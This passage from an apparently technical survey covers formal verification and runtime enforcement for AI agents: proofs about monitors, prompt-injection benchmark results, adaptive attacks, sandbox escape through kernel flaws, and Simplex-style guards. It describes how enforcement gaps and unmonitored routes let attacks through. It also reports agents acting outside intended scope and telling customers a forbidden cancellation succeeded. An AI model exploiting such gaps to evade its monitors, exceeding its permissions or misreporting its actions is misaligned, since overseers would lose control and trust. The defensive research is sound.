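         goes from sI to sI′ on action a with event eI,
         then the specification can go from sM to some sM′
         on the same action a with some event eM,
         where R relates sM′ to sI′ and Q relates eM to eI
safety:  if Π_M(sM, a, eM, sM′) then Π_I(sI, a, eI, sI′)
```

For the payment gateway, the specification's state could be a single number, the supplier's total for the day, while the implementation keeps a list of transfers. R would relate a total to every list that adds up to it. Suppose the list contains €3,000 and €1,500, so the specification's total is €4,500, and the model requests another €1,000. The implementation adds up its list and refuses, and the specification refuses too. Neither state changes, so they still correspond. If a bug made the implementation omit transfers from before noon, it might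 pay the €1,000. The specification would have no matching step, so the proof would fail.

The fourth step is to prove the theorem. For any run of the implementation, the start condition gives a pair of related initial states, and applying the step condition repeatedly builds a run of the specification with the same actions. Dafny has already proved that every such run is safe, and the safety condition implies that the implementation's run is safe too. So every event in every run of the implementation meets the rule, whatever strategy the model follows.

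This applies to a running system only if every real external effect corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It is another name for complete mediation, and they assume it rather than prove it.

### What the proof covered

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework advertised as 100 lines long, with two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. The interface they verified has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder and call only listed tools, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent's workflow.

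These times show that checking is fast for a very small interface. A larger framework such as LangChain may have dozens of action types and more complicated rules for handling them. Each type adds cases to the proof, and Moon and Varshney leave verifying such a framework to future work. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, although *The LLMbda Calculus* makes a similar claim for its interpreter.

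Two Claude models explored the framework's code, wrote the specification and most of the proof, and repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. A model's mistakes in a proof do little harm because Dafny rejects wrong proofs, but Dafny cannot detect when a specification states the wrong requirement or requires nothing.

### Empty specifications

A specification is vacuous if it holds without restricting what the program does. "Every payment the gateway makes is a payment the gateway makes" is an obvious case. Less obvious cases can arise when a language model writes a specification from a program's code. The model may describe what the code already does, including its bugs, and the proof will then succeed.

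Moon and Varshney therefore withheld the code from the step that derives the safety property. That step received only a description of the interface and a template with standard safety rules. Each specification then had to pass three checks:

1. Dafny must be able to parse it and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. A program removes nearly everything from the proof's invariant, the condition that holds at every step, and deletes the contents of its lemmas. Dafny must reject the result. If it still accepts the proof, the specification demanded nothing that needed proving.
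3. A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof. Dafny must reject this version too.

To find out how much withholding the code had helped, they also ran the system with the code visible. The document agent may read only documents on an approved list, and its code records what it has read in a field called `docs_read`. The template had no such field. It had one called `tool_calls`, with this rule:

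```
for every entry c in tool_calls:  c is in allowed_tools
```

Without access to the code, the model used `tool_calls` to represent the documents read, so the rule restricted those documents under that name. With access, the model correctly treated `docs_read` as a separate field and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The list of tool calls therefore stayed empty, and a rule about every entry in an empty list is always true. Dafny proved the rule and the specification passed all three checks, even though no rule limited which documents the agent could read.

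The checks missed this because they damage a different part of the proof, the one that links the two machines. Moon and Varshney propose a fourth check, which would require every field in a safety rule to have an entry in at least one state the system can reach. A company could make the same mistake if its rule covered a field called `payments` while the gateway recorded transfers somewhere else. Trying to prove that a legitimate payment is recorded in `payments` would expose the mistake.

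### Cedar, Agenra and Tether

Three other enforcers have proofs in Lean, the proof checker that Garby and colleagues used. The proofs cover different properties and differ in how closely they follow the code that runs.

The designers of the policy language Cedar modeled it in Lean and proved important properties of its design. *Cedar* (2024) also describes a sound and complete translation of the language into logic. For the solver checks described earlier, this means that if the solver reports that no request can break the payment limit, none can, and if it finds such a request, Cedar would permit it.

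Companies run a separate program written in Rust, an ordinary programming language, rather than the Lean model. Its developers use differential random testing, giving both the same random inputs and looking for different answers. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) considers writing the production version in Lean as well and proving that it matches the model. That would replace testing with proof, but few programmers know Lean, and it lacks many useful libraries. Its compiler also produces C code, and a compiler bug could create a security hole in that code.

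Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, did run their Lean code. Their main example is an agent that has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Before each tool call, compiled Lean functions check where the text came from, whether the address came from the right directory, and how many attempts remain. They deduct the attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt counts too. The theorems cover these functions and show, for instance, that an action gets through only if both the user's permissions and a separate list set by the application allow it, and that no permission exceeds its limit.

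Shivakumar and colleagues also prove results about changes to a policy, where intuition can mislead. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission in the list that fits:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | allowed | refused |
| A or B once; A once | refused | allowed |

Widening the first permission breaks a legitimate task, because deleting A now uses up the permission that B needs. It also allows a deletion that the old policy refused. Agenra searches for a proof that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In a test on 51 policy changes, it found a proof for all 21 that met this condition and for none of the 30 that did not. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the changes themselves and do not present them as typical.

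Such a proof shows that legitimate work remains possible under the new policy, but not that the policy is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two keeps every task possible, but it also allows a second email, whether or not sending it is safe.

The report example also shows that a verified monitor can correctly enforce a policy that has a gap. The first version of the policy allowed any public text to go to Alice, including text unrelated to the report. An added rule fixed this by requiring the text to come from the program that removes private fields. But an attacker could still pass other content through that program, and preventing this required another rule.

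Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with agents that run shell commands. They give this sequence as an example:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site.
2. It copies a sensitive inventory into the report file.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as in step 1.

A monitor that considers each command separately has to treat both uploads the same way. Tether keeps a label for each file. Copying the inventory makes the report sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

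Tether checks what a command does rather than relying on its text, because a script can do almost anything. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. From these records, it infers a list of simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

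Some of the Lean proofs are about the policy language in general and show, for instance, that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing refusal and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Others are about one particular policy with 24 rules, for which Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants that hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no data labelled "secret" ever enters its context. A language model searches for each proof or for a counterexample, and Lean checks the answer.

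### Where the proofs stop

The proofs leave different things in the trusted base:

| Enforcer | What runs | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow (Moon and Varshney) | Python code that Dafny generates | the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny and its compiler, the code that turns the model's text into an action |
| Cedar | Rust code | any difference from the Lean model that testing misses, the facts supplied with each request |
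| Agenra | compiled Lean functions, called from Python | the Python code that translates policies and starts tools, the Lean compiler, the descriptions of what each tool does |
| Tether | Lean code | the inference of actions, the recording of system requests, the network proxy, the Linux kernel, Lean itself |

All four also need complete mediation and a policy that matches what people want.

The largest unproved part of Tether is the inference of actions. If Tether misses a copy, the label on a file will be wrong, and the verified rules will allow a forbidden upload. Sistla and colleagues tested this part by fuzzing it with large numbers of randomly generated plans for moving data between files. They calculated the correct labels directly from each plan, carried out the plan with randomly chosen shell techniques, and compared the labels Tether inferred with the correct ones.

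They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks. 40% of the attacks on the first version succeeded, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. As with seL4, the flaws they describe were in the part without a proof.

A proof can also have gaps. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with only a warning. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects the long-term memory of agents, therefore includes a printout of every axiom its main theorems depend on. The printout lists two of Lean's standard axioms and no `sorry`. But nobody has checked by machine that the Lean model matches the paper's definitions. *PerMIT* gives a written argument for that instead.

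### A general shell and effects outside the model

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover a narrow interface, while many useful agents have a general shell. In PocketFlow, a theorem might guarantee that the agent calls only listed tools, but if one of those tools can run any command, the theorem still permits everything a command can do. Moon and Varshney accept that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

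Tether answers part of the objection by checking what a command did, but its results show how much harder a shell makes enforcement. On two benchmarks of programming and system administration tasks, it blocked all 344 attacks but also stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action, caught about 92% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's policy as text, it stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89% of the attacks.

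Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could model every action. That excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which it can block but not model. Sistla and colleagues also used runs from the benchmarks to improve the policy, so the rate of false alarms may be higher on new tasks. They estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other need a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent that adds a malicious line to a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about data flow.

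Some of the false alarms follow from the method. If an agent searches a whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones. Tether cannot determine whether the agent used the contents of the secret files, so it treats them as used.

A second objection is that the formal model can omit relevant effects even when the interface is narrow. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out concurrency, timing and the hardware. Concurrency alone could break the payment rule. Suppose the day's total for a supplier is €4,000 and two requests for €1,000 arrive at once. If the gateway reads the total for both before updating it for either, it allows both and the total reaches €6,000. Agenra's proofs assume one call at a time, and its software uses a lock to ensure this.

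Timing matters less for the payment rule, because a delay cannot move money. But a planning model could reveal a salary by choosing the hour at which it sends a harmless email, and a proof about the content of emails would not cover that leak.

Moon and Varshney answer both objections by combining a narrow verified interface with isolation underneath. The company can let an agent run any command inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no network connection and no passwords. The agent can affect anything outside only by sending a request through the verified interface. The proof then covers the requests, and the sandbox has to stop everything else. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one such sandbox for Linux, which needs no administrator rights and is designed to avoid the start-up overhead of containers and virtual machines.

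This arrangement is sensible, but the sandbox has usually not been proved correct. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary program take full control of a computer. According to Moon and Varshney, the flaw had been there for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited such a flaw could bypass the interface, even though the theorem about the interface would still be true. Running the sandbox on seL4 would provide a proof for the lower layer too, but programming agents depend on ordinary Linux tools.

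The finance assistant is in a better position because it needs only a few typed tools, not a shell. A proof about its interface therefore covers nearly everything it is supposed to do. The company can also run the payment gateway on a separate computer and keep the bank's password only there. An attacker who took complete control of the assistant's computer could then only send requests to the gateway.

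## How well does enforcement work in tests and in use?

Researchers use benchmarks to measure two things that a proof about the payment gateway does not show: how many invoices the finance assistant can still pay with the gateway in place, and how often it would have made a forbidden payment without it. A benchmark is a set of simulated tasks that a program scores automatically.

### AgentDojo and τ²-Bench

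AgentDojo measures how well agents resist prompt injection. It simulates banking, a Slack workspace, travel booking and office work, each with tools that read and change simulated data. The agent receives a user's request, and in attacked runs some tool results contain an injected instruction with a different goal. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 949 attacked runs, each pairing a task with an attack. *SPA* (2026), one of many papers that use AgentDojo, defines the benchmark's two main measures. Utility is the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and the attack success rate is the fraction of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal succeeds. The two measures need to be read together because an agent that does nothing resists every attack but completes no tasks.

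τ²-Bench measures whether an agent completes customer-service tasks under business rules. One language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent answers with the help of tools that change a database of bookings or orders, and its instructions contain hundreds of lines of rules about matters such as cancellations and refunds. A run succeeds if the database is in the right state at the end. Some of the simulated customers try to mislead the agent, but nobody injects instructions into its documents.

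### FORGE on AgentDojo

FORGE, the event-graph monitor, has some of the most detailed results on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues ran the full set five times for each configuration, with GPT-4o as the agent. With no defence, 25.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.0% of tasks when nobody attacked it. All the configurations below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

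| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a list of tools that a model chose for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With FORGE and a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| With FORGE and the label policy of FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The label policy forbids any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text, while the provenance policy checks each action. Both stopped about the same share of attacks, but the label policy lowered the task completion rate by a further 29 percentage points.

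The provenance policy reduced task completion by 21 percentage points. The list of tools achieved much of the same reduction in attacks while reducing task completion by half as much. However, a list can't stop an attack that needs only the tools on it, and here a model chose the list, so the reduction in attacks was measured but is not guaranteed.

AgentDojo's scoring slightly understates what FORGE prevented. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful if the agent requests the attacker's tool calls, even when the monitor blocks them. When Palumbo and colleagues reclassified those cases, the attack success rates fell to 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for the label policy. The remaining attacks got through because mediation was not complete: they affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

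Palumbo and colleagues obtained the 33.2% figure by applying the label policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, so it reflects how the labels affect utility when untrusted data is not hidden from the planning model. FIDES does hide that data, which lets the model's context keep a less restrictive label. This difference helps explain why Costa and colleagues describe the loss of utility under FIDES as modest.

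FORGE also made the agent slower. The mean time per run rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with the label policy. The median rose only about 6% with the provenance policy, so a minority of slow runs accounts for most of the increase. The check itself took a median of less than one millisecond on τ²-Bench. Much of the extra time probably comes from the additional model calls an agent makes after a refusal.

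### When enforcement raises success

Enforcement helped agents finish their tasks on τ²-Bench. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline's and the shop's rules into Datalog and tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks. They ran each task four times with FORGE and four times without it. The models' instructions included the written rules in both cases.

| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Shop, without FORGE | Shop, with FORGE |
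|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The airline gains came mainly from 33 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one action. The success rate in those combinations rose by an average of 31 percentage points.

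*Reason Less, Verify More*, a study from July 2026, explains how a refusal can help. Suppose a customer talks the agent into cancelling a booking that the airline's rules do not allow it to cancel. The cancellation tool checks only that the booking exists, so it cancels it. The database is now wrong, but the tool reports no error and the agent tells the customer everything went well. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures on the airline tasks were silent in this way. The study's gate, a few lines of Python, looks up the booking before the call runs. If the rules forbid the cancellation, the gate refuses the call and gives a reason, and the agent can still do the right thing.

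Four such gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each condition. Repeating the test with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and the change in the other 24 could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the margin of error for the gain extends almost to zero. FORGE's gain for the same model on the airline tasks gives this result some support, although the two studies used different models to play the customer.

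The gates help only if the tools would otherwise accept a forbidden call. In the shop, many tools already refuse such calls. The gated agent succeeded there in 37 of 64 runs and the ungated one in 40 of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. These built-in refusals probably also explain why FORGE improved the shop results so little.

The gates also have to be correct. Checked against the correct solutions, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls and made no mistakes, but a baggage gate was right in only two of 42 cases. The researchers used the same tasks to write and test the gates, so new tasks might have exposed more errors. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced the same improvement. This is very unlikely in cases where the customer lied about the facts, because the model would then treat the cancellation as allowed.

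A refusal doesn't always lead to a correct solution. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five times. Dantas and colleagues report a much worse result from a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, where enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. They call this the verifier tax and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from one study.

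Sometimes a refusal only delays the task. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a team of GPT-4.1 agents that look for side effects of drugs and must get a supervisor's approval before querying official drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because a blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the mean time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

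Agent-C, which checks each tool call against temporal rules, also raised success on τ-Bench. Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it and complies with the policy. Success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Compliance rose to 100% for both models, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The design guarantees full compliance with the rules as formalised, so the gains in completed tasks are better evidence that the method is useful. These numbers are not comparable with FORGE's, which come from a later benchmark, newer models and a different definition of success.

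### CaMeL, Progent and PRUDENTIA

Figures for different enforcers on AgentDojo often differ in the model, the attacks and the policies, so a comparison within one study is more reliable than one between studies. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents an enforcer of the same name, ran Progent and CaMeL on the same selection of runs:

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
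|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 (31%) | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 337 of 629 (54%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 356 of 629 (57%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |

The order of the rows is plausible. CaMeL fixes its program before it reads any data and allows the least, while Progent can adjust its rules during the run. But SecureClaw's designers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other two systems to their setup. The table also can't be combined with FORGE's, which used 949 attacked runs. About 60% of tasks were completed under both Progent and FORGE's provenance policy, but this doesn't show that the two reduce task completion equally.

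Two other tests found similarly low completion rates for CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed seven of 21 Slack tasks with its policies switched on, and in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) it completed 27.5% of newly written tasks. Wang and colleagues give a much higher figure, provable security on 77% of the tasks evaluated. Missing documentation may explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL's planning model has to write code that processes a tool's output before it has seen any output, so it needs a description of the format. AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave this out. CaMeL's designers added it for their own tests, and tests without it put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

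Kolluri and colleagues report that PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, completes more tasks and relies less on human approval than earlier deterministic defences. They compared it with systems that enforce the same policies but give the planning model no information about them, so the gain comes from better planning rather than looser rules.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks written in advance. A real attacker can try an attack, see whether it worked and revise it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of such retries on seven web agents across 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts per task, the rates were between 30.66% and 95.41%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest initial rate and ended at 65.23%.

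Filters that look for suspicious text have the same weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using injections that a program revised after each result. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent.

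*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that few attacks succeeded against Progent. With an open-weight model and three runs per condition, 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adapted ones succeeded. The adapted attacks all followed one hand-written template, so their lower success rate probably reflects a weak attack rather than evidence that adapting makes attacks less effective.

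*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast among defences meant to stop a model from leaking secrets. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a filter in ordinary code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when it can search for an exact text.

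This is the expected pattern if a defence does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. Enforcement outside the model still fails if the policy is too loose or covers too little. *A2M* (2026) tested label checks inspired by FIDES on the model GLM-4.6, and 11.1% to 22.9% of attacks still succeeded, depending on their type. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. Such a request contains little information from which to derive a policy.

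### What shipped products enforce

Companies mostly ship simpler boundaries than those in the research. For the 21 agent products whose user settings they counted, Wang and colleagues also recorded, from public documentation, which layer of the system enforces the limits:

| Layer | Examples | What an attacker needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | `CLAUDE.md`, Cursor's rules files | a successful prompt injection |
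| The application | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | a bug in the application or a successful prompt injection |
| The agent framework | tool permissions in LangChain and CrewAI | somewhat more than for the application |
| The operating system | sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI | a flaw in the operating system |
| A container or virtual machine | Manus, Devin, OpenClaw with Docker | an escape from the container |
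| The cloud platform | access rules in Amazon Bedrock | a way around the provider's access control |

Five of the 14 mechanisms for written rules depend on the model following its instructions. Many products combine two or three layers. Claude Code, for instance, has a list of blocked commands and an operating-system sandbox. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

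These layers limit which tools, files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. They suit the payment rule, which a company can enforce in the payment service itself, but they do not enforce the mail rule, which depends on where a message's contents came from. Wang and colleagues found eight papers on labelling data for trust but no product that offers it to users. Salesforce labels data inside its platform, but users do not see the labels. The AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES therefore show what is technically possible but are poor evidence about the products people use.

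Palumbo and colleagues added stricter monitoring to an existing product by connecting FORGE to the programming assistant in VS Code. The agent could then publish code only after security scans had covered its latest edits. But FORGE controls only the actions that pass through its instrumentation. If the agent's code opens a network connection by another route, FORGE can't record or block it. A general programming agent has many such routes, and someone has to find and instrument each one.

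Surveys suggest that many companies have not reached this stage. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for the security vendor Cequence Security. In the survey, 65% said that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29.2% of those (about a fifth of all respondents) reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or a financial loss. Although 48.5% were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% granted access according to least privilege. About a third (34.2%) checked authorisation when an agent tried to act, while others relied on periodic reviews (37.6%) or standing permissions (21.3%).

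The sponsor benefits from alarming results, and respondents may have had very different events in mind when they said an agent had gone beyond its scope. The figures on when companies check authorisation are more useful than the 65%, because a company can report its own practice more reliably than it can count its agents' mistakes. Going by these figures, most companies probably still don't use a reference monitor, which checks every action as it happens.

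### What benchmarks cannot show about a guarantee

Newer models have made AgentDojo's fixed attacks less informative. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an authorisation gateway on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. Two current models resisted every attack without any defence, so the gateway could not improve on that result. It reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, as the finance assistant's payment rule would. The gateway may still be useful, because it blocked all seven tool calls the models made that served the attacker, and the results from *BrowseSafe++* show that an attack success rate near zero can rise quickly when the attacker adapts.

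Researchers can measure the strength of the barrier separately from that of the model by assuming that the attack on the model has already worked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the monitor must handle the forbidden request whether or not the model would have made it. This tests the intended guarantee much more directly, since the payment rule is supposed to hold even if an attacker controls the planning model.

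A benchmark result covers only the requests in the benchmark. CaMeL's record of no successful attacks in 629 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, even if the runs were independent and future attacks resembled these. For one group of attacks on its own agent, *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that its results show at best that the agent resists between 92.4% and 100% of them. Success rates can also change on new cases. In *The Devil is in the Context*, no attack succeeded on the selected original cases, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were only about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single attack.

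More runs would narrow these ranges, but a benchmark also supplies some of the conditions a guarantee depends on. In AgentDojo, the agent can act only through the simulated tools, so a monitor that covers those tools has complete mediation. The researchers also know which data an attacker can write to, so they can label it correctly. A company has to establish both conditions itself. The finance assistant could score perfectly on simulated payments and still have an unmonitored browser on its real computer.

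## What does an enforced boundary prove about the whole system's behaviour?

A proof about the payment gateway covers every request, but it is a proof about events at the gateway, and the company cares about what happens to its money. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three premises:

```
1  Every event that passes the boundary satisfies the policy.
2  Every effect on the world passes the boundary.
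3  If every effect satisfies the policy, the world has the wanted property.
Therefore the world has the wanted property.
```

Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its assistant never pays a supplier more than €5,000 a day. A verified gateway that counts only outgoing payments provides premise 1. Premise 2 is complete mediation, which the company can establish by keeping the bank password only on the gateway's computer. Premise 3 is arithmetic. If the gateway's transfers to a supplier total at most €5,000 a day and there are no others, the supplier receives no more than that. None of the premises is about the planning model, so the conclusion holds whatever the model does. Moon and Varshney's theorem about agent frameworks has the same form, with premise 2 as an assumption.

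Now suppose the property we want is "the assistant never pays a false invoice". Premises 1 and 2 still hold, but premise 3 fails. An approved supplier can bill the company €4,900 for goods it never delivered, and paying that bill satisfies the policy.

A cleverer rule about payees and amounts would not help, because the gateway receives the same request whether or not Dupont delivered the goods. A boundary can guarantee a property only if any two situations that produce the same events at the boundary either both have the property or both lack it.

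The company can give the gateway more information, for instance by requiring a matching delivery note from the warehouse. The gateway can then guarantee that it never pays without a delivery note. To conclude that it never pays for missing goods, the company also has to assume that every note records a real delivery, which is a claim about warehouse staff. If the company requires a manager's approval instead, it has to assume that managers recognise false invoices. That assumption is harder to justify if managers rely on summaries written by the planning model, because the model can then influence the judgement meant to check it.

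The argument also proves only that certain things will not happen, not that the assistant does its work. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. Run-time monitors, the most mature approach in their review, gave guarantees for only single steps or short sequences.

### Enforcement as an assumption in a larger proof

A modest guarantee can still be useful as a step in another argument. Suppose the company wants to show that the assistant can't overdraw its bank account. There are 20 approved suppliers, the account holds at least €100,000 every morning, and nobody else withdraws money from it:

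```
gateway:  if the list has at most 20 suppliers,
          then the day's payments are at most €100,000
account:  if the day's payments are at most €100,000
          and the balance starts at €100,000 or more,
          then the balance never falls below zero
```

This is assume–guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove something about each part under stated assumptions, then check that other parts guarantee those assumptions. Neither proof involves the planning model, the least predictable part of the system. But if a clerk adds a 21st supplier, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the gateway's code still meets its specification.

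Software can enforce some of a proof's assumptions, such as a limit on the length of a list, but it can't control conditions such as the weather. When a proof assumes something about a component's surroundings, the system needs a monitor that detects when the assumption stops being true and a simpler fallback that takes over. For the finance assistant, the operating domain (which engineers call the operational design domain, or ODD) might be invoices in euros from EU suppliers, and the fallback might be to put any other invoice in a queue for a clerk.

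### Simplex and a drone with a fence

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a standard design for such handovers, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. The switch has to act while the system is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If the system starts in a recoverable state, and the switch hands over control before the capable controller can take the system out of the recoverable states, the system stays safe by the same kind of induction as in the gateway's proof.

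Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that an AI flies and that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a geofence. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if necessary. To see what the proof involves, suppose the aircraft is a drone that can fly at up to 20 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared. The navigation system checks the position ten times a second, and the override takes another 0.4 seconds to act:

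| Allowance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the measured position | | 5 m |
| Flight before braking starts | 0.5 s × 20 m/s | 10 m |
| Braking | 20² ÷ (2 × 4) | 50 m |
| Total | | 65 m |

If the guard takes over whenever the measured distance to the fence is 65 metres or less, the drone never crosses it, even if the AI flies straight at the fence at full speed. But in a square field with sides of 500 metres, this rule leaves the AI only the inner 370 by 370 metres, about 55% of the area. A guard that also measured speed could let a slow drone come closer, but its proof would be longer.

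The calculation assumes the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If a strong tailwind reduces this to 2.5, braking takes 80 metres instead of 50, and the drone can end up 30 metres outside the fence. The wind limit is therefore part of the operating domain, and the drone needs a wind sensor as well as a position sensor. The monitor must act before the wind reaches the limit, because the fallback is also proved safe only within that limit.

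A shield applies the same idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. It uses a model of the surroundings to calculate which actions leave the controller able to avoid failure, and it blocks the rest. Suppose each 100 metres of flight uses one or two units of a drone's battery, depending on the wind, and the drone must never run out of power away from its charger. The program that builds the shield starts with every combination of distance and charge in which the drone still has power. It removes those in which every action might lead to a failure or to a combination already removed, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining combinations have at least two units for every 100 metres to the charger.

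When the drone is 300 metres out with seven units left, the shield blocks it from flying another 100 metres outwards. That move wouldn't empty the battery, but it could leave the drone with only five units when it might need eight to get back. The shield allows the drone to hover for a moment, because that uses one unit and leaves six, which is just enough to return. Like the fence, the shield depends on its model. In a storm that used three units per 100 metres, it would allow moves that left the drone unable to get back.

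### Guards that assume little about the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for building AI systems in this way generally, so that safety depends as little as possible on the learned parts. Part of their case is that testing alone would take too long to show that a system is reliable enough. A commercial aircraft, for example, is allowed a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for some time without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for that long again without failing. Showing the required reliability by testing alone would therefore take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

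Aircraft engineers avoid this because they understand why their systems work. If analysis of the design makes them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, a period of testing without failure supports confidence in about ten times as much operation. They can then test for 10,000 hours, approve the system for its first 100,000 hours, and use that experience to approve more. This argument may not be available for learned components, since nobody can explain in enough detail why their weights produce the right behaviour. It can be made for a short conventional guard, and the system's safety then depends on the guard.

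A guard needs accurate information about the world. The drone's guard gets its position from ordinary navigation equipment. A self-driving car's guard also needs to know where the pedestrians are, and the best available source is usually the same kind of learned perception that the guard is supposed to protect against. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, "unknown" and a bicycle again, so it never correctly predicted her path. Proving the braking code correct wouldn't have helped if that code relied on the same classifications.

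A guard can use something simpler, such as radar connected to the brakes, which can be assured but is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Braking too often is also unpleasant and possibly dangerous.

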